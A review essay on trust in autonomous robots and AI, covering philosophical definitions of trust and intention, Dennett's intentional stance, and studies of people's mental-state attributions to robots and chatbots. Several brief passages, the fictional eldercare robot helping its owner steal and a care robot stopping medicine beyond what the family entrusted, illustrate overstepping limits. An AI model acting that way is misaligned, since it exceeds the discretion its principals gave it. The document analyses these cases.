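# Trust in autonomous robots and the attribution of good intentions to machines

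## What do trust, intention and autonomy mean?

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and robotics study when people will depend on a machine that chooses its own actions, whether it is wise to do so, and whether this dependence is at all like the trust people place in one another. Someone who trusts a doctor or a friend usually expects good will as well as competence. It is much less clear whether people expect good will from a robot, or whether a robot could have any, partly because "trust", "intention" and "autonomy" each have more than one meaning.

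A hypothetical case helps to distinguish those meanings. A care robot looks after an old man at night. His medicine is due at two o'clock, when he is fast asleep. If the robot wakes him, he takes the dose on time but loses some sleep. If it does not, he rests but may take the medicine late or miss it. His daughter has gone home and left the decision to the robot.

Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, looked for common ground in how different disciplines wrote about trust within and between firms. They defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability" based on "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) quotes the same definition in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* and applies it to machines.

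The daughter clearly accepts vulnerability, or accepts it on her father's behalf, but the words "intentions or behavior" can be read in two ways. On one reading, she trusts the robot as long as she expects it to behave well, an expectation that a good thermostat could also meet. On the other, she must expect it to have good intentions, in which case either the robot has intentions or she is mistaken about what sort of thing it is. Rousseau and colleagues had little reason to choose between the two, presumably because they were writing about people and firms. Roboticists tend to define trust in terms of behaviour. Kuipers holds that an agent earns trust by consistently following its society's norms. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in research on human-robot interaction, but the ones they list mostly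 concern what the other party will do, such as help one reach one's goals or refrain from harmful acts.

### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as needed, regardless of its motives or whether it has any. People rely on chairs and the weather in this sense, to use two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. A person can rely on something happening while doubting that it will, because reliance requires only planning around the supposition that it will happen, according to the philosopher Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust*.

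Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal, or at least of being let down. Suppose a nurse has to leave her ward for an hour. She sets an alarm clock beside a patient's bed and asks a colleague to look in at two. She relies on both, and will be disappointed if the clock stops. But if the colleague forgets or can't be bothered, he has let her down. She may resent this and expect an apology, whereas it would make no sense to resent the clock.

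Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, argued that trust differs from other kinds of reliance because it depends on good will, meaning concern for the interests of the person who trusts. Her examples show that people can rely on others without trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people who no longer trust may still have to buy there, and may rely on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never undertaken to tell them the time. People can also rely and trust at once, as when customers rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit and trust him to want them unharmed. Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about whether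 that is good will.

The nurse predicts that her colleague will look in, just as she predicts that the alarm will ring, but she also holds that he ought to. Margaret Urban Walker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of her work, describes this as expecting people to act as they should, and not simply as we assume they will. Someone's predictability can even be a reason not to trust them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Because his reaction is predictable, nobody will risk telling him anything.

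English hides the distinction because "should" can express either kind of expectation. Someone who says "the alarm should have gone off" usually means that a prediction failed or the product is faulty, while "he should have looked in" is a reproach. When the daughter complains that the robot should have woken her father, she could mean either, or she could be reproaching the manufacturer. Wacquez and colleagues report that people often do hold robots to the kind of expectation that leads to reproach when it isn't met, even when they have no reason to think the robot intended anything.

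### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues asked what makes one person in an organisation seem trustworthy to another. They reviewed over twenty earlier accounts, some listing as many as ten qualities, and reduced the qualities to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. They treat these as reasons to trust someone, and define trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

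Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. It is specific to that domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because few people would credit someone with integrity for faithfully pursuing profit at any cost in his dealings with them. In a footnote, Mayer and colleagues observe that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list for what makes a speaker credible: intelligence, character and good will.

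Their main illustration is a mentor and a younger employee. A mentor who knows the company well has the ability to help, and one whose deeds match his words has integrity. The employee might still hesitate to confess a mistake to him, since a manager with ability and integrity but no particular attachment to her could use the confession in whatever way best served the company. Benevolence would lead him to protect her. But benevolence alone is not enough either, because a kind mentor who does not know what to tell whom can ruin her career.

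Two of the three qualities, ability and integrity, apply fairly easily to the care robot. It has ability if it can tell deep sleep from light sleep and does not confuse one pill with another. It has something like integrity if it keeps to rules that the family accepts, such as never giving a dose without the man's consent. Benevolence is harder to apply. The mentor's help is evidence that he cares because nobody requires it or rewards him for it. The robot does what its makers built it to do, and it is not obvious what would count as doing more. Researchers on human-robot interaction have nevertheless used all three qualities to classify robots' failures. In Wacquez and colleagues' version, a robot breaches benevolence when it *appears* to act with ill intent, a wording that avoids any claim about what goes on inside the machine.

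Mayer and colleagues similarly restrict their definition to parties "perceived to act and react with volition" by the trusting person, so it covers the care robot only if the daughter sees the robot that way. They write that a perceived lack of any of the three qualities can undermine trust, but that a meaningful amount may develop without high levels of all three. This leaves open how much trust can survive when one quality is weak. If the daughter thinks the robot is able and rule-abiding but has no opinion about its benevolence, their model does not determine whether she trusts it.

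### How a robot makes its own decisions

Kuipers gives a modest account of robot autonomy. An intelligent robot senses its surroundings and builds its own model of them. People supply its goals and its planning algorithms, which search for a course of action. The robot "makes its own decisions" in the sense that these algorithms generate subgoals as the situation requires. It does not have to look like a person, and Kuipers counts a self-driving car as a robot.

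The standard rule for such choices, which Kuipers takes from the leading textbook of artificial intelligence, is to pick the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a | e) = Σ P(s′ | a, e) × U(s′)

Here *a* is an action, *e* is the evidence, and the sum runs over every state *s′* that might result. *P* is the probability of that state and *U* is its desirability, expressed as a number. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the designers of the care robot score a late dose at −10 and a broken night at −3. The robot estimates from the old man's breathing that there is an 80 per cent chance he will wake by himself in time. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Waking him ensures he gets the dose on time but has a utility of −3, so the robot waits, and its planner adds the subgoals of fetching water and checking him again in ten minutes. The robot would wake him if its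 estimate were below 70 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, waiting would have an expected utility of −4.

People chose the −10 and the −3 and wrote the rule that combines them, but no one chose to let this man sleep on this night. A person's autonomy usually includes more than this, since a person can ask whether the goals are worth having. But even a machine's more limited autonomy can produce results that nobody wanted. Kuipers mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which an eldercare robot told to keep its owner active and healthy helps him resume his career as a jewel thief. The robot follows its instructions exactly, but it adopts a subgoal that its makers would never have approved.

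This is also where autonomy matters to trust. In Baier's analysis, trusting usually means handing over something one values, along with some discretion about how to look after it. An alarm clock has no such discretion. The discretion has limits, as in Baier's example of a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. The daughter has left the robot to judge when her father takes his medicine, but not whether he still needs it. A robot that stopped the pills because he slept better without them would have gone beyond what she entrusted to it.

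### Intention, cause, goal and side effect

In everyday use, an intention is what an agent is trying to bring about. Suppose the robot does wake the old man. He sits up and swallows the pill, he is tired at breakfast, and the noise of the robot's wheels makes the dog downstairs bark. The robot caused all of this. The barking was a mere effect, since nothing in the plan concerned the dog and the robot's model did not predict it. The tiredness was a side effect, because the model predicted it and counted it as a drawback, but no step of the plan was there to produce it. The goal was for him to take the pill on time, and waking him was a means to that goal. Nobody wanted him awake for its own sake, but a human nurse who did the same would have woken him intentionally.

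A rough test of whether an outcome was intended is to ask whether the plan would have failed without it. The robot's plan would have failed if the man had slept through its efforts, so waking him was intended. His tiredness the next morning was not, because the plan would still have succeeded if he had felt fresh.

A night attendant might wake the same patient at the same hour and give him the same pill, but do it because a tired patient is less trouble the next day. The patient's tiredness would then be the goal and his medication the side effect, the reverse of the robot's case, though a camera would record no difference. Whether a person is acting benevolently depends on this kind of difference. The robot's case is more complicated because its goal came from its designers and the family, while its planner produced the subgoal of waking him. Philosophers also dispute whether a target inside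 a planner amounts to an intention at all.

### The intentional stance

We can predict what a machine will do by talking about its aims without first settling that dispute. Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of the computer's parts and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but far too laborious in practice. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the computer will work as its designers intended. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example of a motel alarm clock, which a traveller can use without thinking about its mechanism. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the computer, treats these as its beliefs and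 desires, and works out the most rational thing for it to do. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best to ask what a good player would do next. The daughter takes the intentional stance when she thinks that the robot knows the medicine is due, wants her father rested, and will therefore give him a few more minutes.

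Dennett capitalises "Intentional" and uses it to cover belief, hope and fear as well as the everyday sense of intending to do something. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He does not claim that it really has them, and someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same predictions. People choose a stance for practical reasons and may switch. For example, the daughter who finds the robot motionless in the hall will stop wondering what it wants and check the battery. Taking the intentional stance toward a machine does not amount to trusting it. A chess player may assume that a computer has the goal of beating him, and he plans his defence accordingly.

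## When do people see intentions in a robot?

People see aims in things far simpler than a chess computer. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving geometric figures, such as triangles and circles. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), the viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The figures had no faces or limbs, so the viewers had to rely almost entirely on their movement.

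One explanation, which Freire and colleagues take from Justin Barrett's work on the origins of religion, is that people detect agents too readily because missing one was once more dangerous than a false alarm. Someone who mistook a wind-blown bush for a predator lost a little time, but someone who failed to notice a real predator could be eaten. This could explain why a person jumps when a robot vacuum cleaner turns toward him, but it doesn't show whether he still attributes a purpose to the machine a minute later.

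Words can have the same effect as movement. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy because of fairly superficial cues in its replies. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules even to ordinary computers. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes one of the experiments by Nass's group. People worked with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on a computer in another room or on a paper questionnaire. Those who used the same computer rated it more favourably, much as people tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion.

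The people who behaved like this generally agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as human. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon therefore called the behaviour mindless, meaning that a familiar cue sets off a social habit before the person considers whether it fits. When researchers repeated early experiments of this kind about thirty years later, they found that people no longer responded socially to desktop computers, perhaps because they had grown used to them. The daughter who thanks her father's care robot may therefore be acting out of a habit that could fade.

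### Choosing between two descriptions

Politeness is at best indirect evidence of what people think is going on inside a machine. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) tried to measure these beliefs more directly with a questionnaire called the InStance test. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of the childlike humanoid robot iCub doing something, such as grasping an object or looking at a person, with two sentences below them. One sentence explains the robot's behaviour mechanically, for example by calibration or a malfunction, and the other mentally, for example by desire or curiosity. Participants move a slider, which starts at 50, toward whichever sentence seems more plausible. A score of 0 is wholly mechanical and 100 is wholly mental.

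The 106 Italian speakers who took the test had an average score of 40.73, so they leaned slightly toward the mechanical descriptions. But the averages for individual items ran from about 10 to 78, although iCub appeared in all of them with the same expression. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Answers also tended to cluster toward the ends of the scale. The overall average combines scenes that most people explained mechanically with scenes that most people explained mentally, so it doesn't mean that people thought iCub had part of a mind.

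Marchesi and colleagues found that the average score was significantly above 0 and concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance toward a humanoid robot. This is very weak evidence, because the slider can't go below 0. A few people who occasionally moved it toward the mental description would be enough to produce that result, and people who answered at random would average about 50. The variation between items is better evidence, because random answers would not make some scenes score seven times as high as others.

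The test also lacks a human baseline. The researchers tried to make one by replacing iCub with a person, but participants found it very strange to read about a person in mechanical terms and thought the person in the pictures seemed robotic. The InStance score can therefore show that one robot or situation prompts more mental descriptions than another, but not how far a robot falls short of a human.

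People seem to see more intention in a robot when it is with a person, so a care robot may seem to have more of a mind when it bends over a patient's bed than when it is charging in the hall. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the items to 353 French speakers and kept the twelve that were most statistically consistent with one another. These fell into two groups, which they interpreted as scenes with a human partner and scenes with the robot alone. The average score was 50.78 for the scenes with a partner and 30.62 for the others. Marchesi and colleagues had found no such grouping in their statistical analysis, but the item scores they published show a similar gap: the thirteen scenes with at least one person in them average about 50, and the rest about 35.

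### Explanations in people's own words

One drawback of having participants choose between two ready-made sentences is that neither may have occurred to them before. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez repeats a general criticism of self-reports, that people may work out an answer from the wording of the question even if they had perceived nothing of the sort beforehand.

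Researchers can partly avoid this by asking people to explain in their own words what a robot did, and then classifying the explanations. The classification depends on small differences in wording. Suppose the daughter sees the care robot leave her father asleep at two o'clock. If she says "it thought he'd wake up by himself", she explicitly attributes a belief to the robot. If she says "because he was about to wake up", she mentions no mental state, but she still gives something like the robot's reason, since the fact that he was about to wake could affect the robot only if the robot had registered it. If she says "the timer was set for ten past", she gives a cause but no reason.

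Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who study how people explain robots' behaviour, expect people to give reasons for it fairly often. In a passage that Páez quotes, they argue that autonomous and intelligent systems will almost always show some signs of intentional agency, such as initiative, planning and decision making. In their view, once these signs lead people to see a system as an intentional agent, people will explain its behaviour as they explain one another's. Páez accepts that this sounds natural but considers the evidence inconclusive.

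At least one experiment, described by Marchesi and colleagues, has directly compared a robot with a person. Participants saw pictures and short descriptions of Ellis, who was either a person or a humanoid robot, doing things such as making a fantastic cake or burning it. They rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. The ratings were very similar for the robot and the person. However, participants were less confident of their ratings for the robot, so they may have meant something weaker by the same rating when they gave it to a machine. Páez's criticism also applies to this experiment, because the researchers supplied the explanations.

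### What makes attribution more likely

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke's systematic review of the experiments, *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022), found that researchers from different disciplines described and measured the phenomenon quite differently. Still, according to Rao and colleagues' summary of the review, people attribute more mental states to robots that look human and to robots that behave socially by meeting their gaze, gesturing or expressing emotion. Most of these studies relied on verbal measures such as rating scales (*Mental state attribution to educational robots*, 2023), so Páez's worry applies to much of this evidence too.

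A robot's behaviour can affect the mental abilities people attribute to it. *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (Gena, Manini and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the small humanoid robot NAO acted as if it was afraid that a malfunction would wipe its memory. Participants felt empathy for it and gave it higher scores for emotional intelligence than a control group did. The researchers suggest only a possible correlation between empathy and the attribution of mental states, and the robot's script may have raised both directly.

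Designers can give a robot a face or a frightened voice without changing how it makes decisions. If the care robot had large eyes that followed the old man around the room, its planner would still compare the same two utilities and wake him at the same threshold. But his daughter might be more willing to say that the robot wants him to sleep. This would not show whether she also trusted it more.

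People also differ in how readily they attribute human qualities to robots. In a study that compared NAO with a more mechanical-looking robot, five-year-olds were more inclined than seven- and nine-year-olds to treat the robots as human, whichever robot they saw. Among adults, beliefs and habits of thought seem to matter. In research described by Freire and colleagues, East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (roughly, that objects and natural things can have a spirit) were more likely to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute emotion, but not thought.

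Spatola and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding thinking gave slightly more mental descriptions of robots, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two groups of scenes. They had expected such people to be more open to mechanical explanations, because these take more effort to construct. The correlations are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if people saw minds in machines just because they hadn't thought very hard.

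### Machine, tool or companion

What people hear about a machine can also change what they attribute to it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but the middle part of each was based on a different one of Dennett's stances. One explained the mechanisms by which a language model produces text (the physical stance), one explained what tasks it is good for (the design stance), and one presented it as a possible companion with intentions of its own (the intentional stance).

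Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained without the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants were not merely repeating what they had just heard. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower the ratings compared with no video.

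The kind of capacity made a much larger difference than the video did:

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (e.g. remembering, reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (e.g. having intentions, self-awareness) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (e.g. feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities that received similar ratings, then labelled the groups. "Having intentions" fell into the group they call emotional, together with free will, thoughts and beliefs. So participants treated intention as different from the things a clever machine can do. They readily granted that a language model reasons and remembers, but their average rating for the group that includes intentions was close to the bottom of the scale, even after a video that encouraged them to think otherwise.

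A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, produced the same effect of the companion video on a shorter list of ten capacities. This time the participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. They went along with its answers about three times in four, and the video they had watched made little difference. The one exception was answers that contradicted themselves, which people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for all participants. Describing a system differently can apparently change what people say about its mind without much affecting how they use it, at least for trivia questions with nothing at stake.

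### When an AI is ironic

All of these measures depend on people reporting their own judgements. Rao and colleagues also measured brain activity. They tested irony because an ironic remark makes sense only if the speaker did not mean it literally. Their 59 participants, all native Mandarin speakers, read short scripted dialogues. In one, somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other speaker replies "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, the first speaker has been eating salad. The researchers gave both groups the same dialogues, but told 30 participants that both speakers were human and the other 29 that the replies came from an AI companion.

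Afterwards the participants went back over the dialogues and classified the replies that did not fit what the first speaker had said. Those who thought a person was replying chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times, while those who thought it was an AI chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. Each participant had read 40 ironic dialogues, so people saw irony in roughly 70 per cent of the replies they thought were human and 55 per cent of those they thought were an AI's. When they did see irony, both groups were about equally likely to call it sarcastic or humorous.

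Irony also changed brain responses less when the reply came from the AI. The researchers used scalp electrodes to compare responses to the crucial word ("healthily" in the example) in ironic and literal versions. About 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, the difference between the two versions was 0.50 microvolts for human replies and 0.21 for the AI's. A later response, from 450 milliseconds onward, is often linked to reinterpreting a remark. There the difference was 0.62 microvolts for human replies and 0.35 for the AI's. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt a "partial" intentional stance toward AI, making less effort to infer the intention behind its words.

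The behavioural result is fairly convincing, because only the label differed. But someone who says that an AI misunderstood still treats it as something that understands. People misunderstand too, and calling a reply a misunderstanding means taking the intentional stance toward the speaker. The participants may have doubted the AI's intelligence more than its capacity to intend anything.

The brain results are harder to interpret because the researchers explained smaller responses in two ways. They took a smaller response to the AI's irony than to a person's as a sign that participants were less inclined to look for an intention. But among participants who read the AI's replies, the later response was also smaller in those who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy, and the researchers took this to mean that these participants understood the irony with less effort. Both interpretations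 could be correct, but the size of the signal alone can't show which one applies. The study was also fairly small, and the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance.

Earlier brain-imaging studies have not settled the matter. Páez mentions an experiment in which people's brains responded differently during rock-paper-scissors depending on whether they believed their opponent was a human or a machine. He also says Krach and colleagues (2008) found that brain regions associated with thinking about other minds did not respond to artificial opponents, however human they looked. But Rao and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that activity in such regions increases as a robot becomes more human-like. Even where the findings are clear, a region that is active when people think about minds may also be active for other reasons.

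### Belief, shorthand or depiction

Suppose the daughter tells her brother that the robot "wanted to let Dad sleep". She may believe that it has wants. She may be using "wanted" as shorthand for the planner giving waiting a higher expected utility than waking him. Or she may be treating the robot as a depiction of a character, a considerate night nurse, much as a puppet can depict a princess. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer proposed in 2023 that people understand social robots in this third way. People in a pantomime audience respond to a depiction when they shout to warn the hero that the villain is behind him. They know the danger isn't real, so nobody climbs onto the stage to help, but their warning isn't shorthand for a remark about the actors either.

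On any of these accounts, the daughter would move an InStance slider toward the mental description. Marchesi and colleagues accept that people may only be treating robots *as if* they had mental states. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) discusses the same distinction, between attributing a mental state to a robot and believing that the state exists. The belief need not affect prediction, as Dennett's remark about "belief-analogues" implied. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, think that people generally don't reflect on whether a robot's mental states are real when they use them to predict and explain its behaviour. They say they know of no evidence that people's beliefs on this point make a difference, whether the states are attributed to robots, cartoon characters, thermostats or other human beings.

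If they are right, experiments that ask people to predict or explain what a robot does will never distinguish between the three accounts. Researchers would have to look at behaviour that depends on whether people believe the robot's mental states are real. For example, the robot could ask not to be switched off, and the experimenters could then leave a participant alone with it after offering a small payment for switching it off. A participant who believes that the robot minds has a reason to refuse the money, while one who speaks of its wishes only as shorthand does not. A participant who is following a story might play along at first by refusing, but should take the money once a technician has opened the robot's back and broken the illusion.

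Another approach is to ask people both what the nurse is thinking and what is happening inside the machine, where researchers usually ask only one question. People who see a depiction should find both questions sensible and answer them differently, just as theatregoers can say that Hamlet is dead and that the actor is taking off his make-up. People who believe the robot has thoughts should mention them in both answers. People who mention thoughts only as shorthand should be happy to stop when asked to be exact, or when a mechanical explanation predicts the robot better. Páez observes that the feeling of understanding a robot through its supposed mental states can disappear quickly when it does something unexpected, which is consistent with shorthand.

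Non-verbal measures, such as where people look when a robot has wrong information about an object's location, would show whether people keep track of a robot's beliefs without being prompted. In one preliminary comparison, verbal and non-verbal measures did not always agree, and they diverged more when the robot's belief was harder to work out. But a pantomime audience also looks toward the cupboard where the villain wrongly thinks the hero is hiding, so eye movements would not show whether people think the robot really has beliefs or only see it as portraying a character that does.

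The existing experiments provide the clearest evidence against the idea that literal belief is common. People who were polite to computers denied that computers were human, and Chen and colleagues' participants gave low ratings when asked directly about intentions and similar capacities. Shorthand explains why people use mental words so freely, but not why they are polite to a computer or feel sorry for NAO, since neither politeness nor sympathy helps anyone predict a machine. Depiction can explain the sympathy and perhaps the politeness, although Nass and Moon's account of mindless habit explains the politeness at least as well. None of these experiments directly compared the accounts.

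One person may also fit different accounts at different times. The daughter might speak in shorthand when she reads the robot's log in the morning, and play along with the idea that it is a kindly nurse when she says goodnight to it in front of her father. If she can't bring herself to switch it off one night, she may not know whether she has started to believe the idea.

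## Does trust in a robot depend on believing that it means well?

A daughter may say that a care robot wants her father to sleep without trusting the robot to look after him. If she does trust it, she may do so because it has never missed a dose of his medicine, because she thinks it means well, or both. Researchers can only tell these reasons apart by measuring them separately, which many of their questionnaires don't do.

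### Reliability and character

According to a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines comes from a 2004 article by Lee and See. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when she is vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome. They also distinguished a machine's performance, process and purpose, which are roughly how well it does its job, how it does that job and what it is for.

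These correspond loosely to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues looked for in people, but they can also apply to a machine that has no character. The daughter can ask whether the manufacturer built the care robot to keep her father well or to let a nursing company employ fewer people at night. She doesn't have to assume that the robot itself has any view.

Questionnaire items about purpose can easily fail to measure whether people believe a robot has good intentions. One scale that uses the same division includes the sample item "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". A robot built to cheat old people could get full marks on that item. Everett and colleagues similarly note that these items concern what the developers designed the machine for and don't establish that it has good intentions.

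Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's sixteen-item scale measures judgments of character more directly. It has a performance part, which covers reliability (whether one "can count on" the robot) and capability (whether it is "skilled"), and a moral part, which covers sincerity ("authentic") and ethicality ("has integrity"). A robot can score high on one part and low on the other. The scale records only how participants judge the robot, so they can give it a high moral score and be wrong.

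A purely performance-based scale would miss some reasons people distrust a robot. Suppose two care robots each bring an old man the right pill at the right time on 99 nights out of 100, but one also listens to what he says in his sleep and passes it to his insurer. Even after finding out, his daughter would rate both robots as equally reliable, but she would probably want only the one that doesn't eavesdrop in the house. Everett and colleagues give a real example: autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

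Everett and colleagues compare twelve scales, and only six have items on both performance and morality. Even those scales can't distinguish the two if researchers add all the items into one total. The widely used trust in automation scale, for example, includes "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" among its twelve items but has no subscales. Someone who finds a robot competent but dishonest can therefore get the same total as someone who finds it honest but incompetent.

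How much moral judgements matter to trust seems to vary with the machine. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, judgements of performance and of morality were both correlated with overall trust across twenty AI systems. Performance was the better indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality was the better one for autonomous killer drones. A care robot presumably falls in between, since a family has reason to worry both that it will give the wrong pill and about whose interests it serves.

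According to another preprint in the review, people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", and think of AI as something that can have good intentions. This is hard to reconcile with the very low ratings Chen and colleagues' participants gave language models for intentions and similar capacities. Part of the explanation may be that people use "trust" loosely, since they also say they trust a ladder.

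Researchers can avoid some of these wording problems by watching what people do. In the trust game, a standard economics experiment, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. The amount sent is supposed to measure trust. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does. A participant who sends it ten dollars may be guessing how someone programmed it, without considering whether it will be tempted to keep the money. Most studies of AI advice use a simpler measure, which is whether people change their minds when the machine disagrees with them.

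### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used this measure to test whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT are more willing to follow it. They recruited American adults to match the census by age and gender, and analysed the results of 410. In each of 40 rounds, participants judged which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. They then saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could switch to it.

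The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants. The advice differed from their answers in 39 per cent of rounds, and they switched in 58 per cent of those. Switching did not help them on average, and participants who got better advice were not noticeably more willing to take it.

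Either before or after this task, participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten concerned experience (the capacity to feel), such as happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43 per cent of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

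Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took its advice more often, and this link was strong. When Colombatto and colleagues analysed both ratings together, participants who rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel higher took its advice somewhat less often. This second link was weak, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, supported both links.

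Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice, which would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences between people. The Bayesian analysis didn't support a negative link over no link, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one. The experiment therefore counts against the common worry that people who think ChatGPT is conscious will follow its advice more readily, at least when the advice is about populations, but it doesn't show that they are wary of its advice.

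At the end of the experiment, participants reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general. Those who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT tended to say they trusted it more (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more. For trust in its advice about countries, the correlation was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive.

Participants' stated trust was related to their behaviour. General trust had a correlation of 0.41 with taking advice, and trust in the advice about countries had one of 0.58. Perhaps those who saw consciousness in ChatGPT were thinking of conversations about their own lives when they said they trusted it in general. It is also possible that some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about, which would produce a correlation between two ratings without making anyone more likely to switch from Colombia to Germany.

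People can also say they trust a machine less than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their minds about as much after advice from either.

Colombatto and colleagues asked about twenty mental states, but good will was not among them. The ten kinds of experience included admiration and hope, but also fear and resentment, and people might reasonably hesitate to take advice from a machine that could resent them. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. A participant's rating of ChatGPT's capacity for experience doesn't show whether she thought it cared about her or served her interests.

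The link between rating ChatGPT high on experience and taking less of its advice may also reflect who gave the high ratings. Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice, while those who often used assistants such as Siri took more. The experiment recorded people's existing beliefs, so it can't show whether changing those beliefs would change how much advice they took.

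### Friendly chatbots and an attentive dog

Experimenters can get closer to causes by changing how the machine behaves. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth (friendliness) and competence, in every combination. Another group of participants used a chatbot that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). In all, 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with these chatbots about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

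The participants rated the chatbots on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the average rating rose from the lowest to the highest level of each quality.

| Quality | Rise in trust | Rise in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | No reliable change |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | 0.49 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. The exact ratio means little, because it depends on how incompetent or unfriendly the researchers made the worst versions. Still, the results suggest a chatbot can become much more trusted without seeming any more like a person.

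Warmth increased trust a little, possibly because the warmer chatbots seemed to mean well. But participants also rated the warmest chatbots 0.40 points more competent than the coldest ones, so some of the extra trust may have come from a belief that a friendly chatbot knew more. The participants' average age was about 21. Google funded the work and employs some of the researchers.

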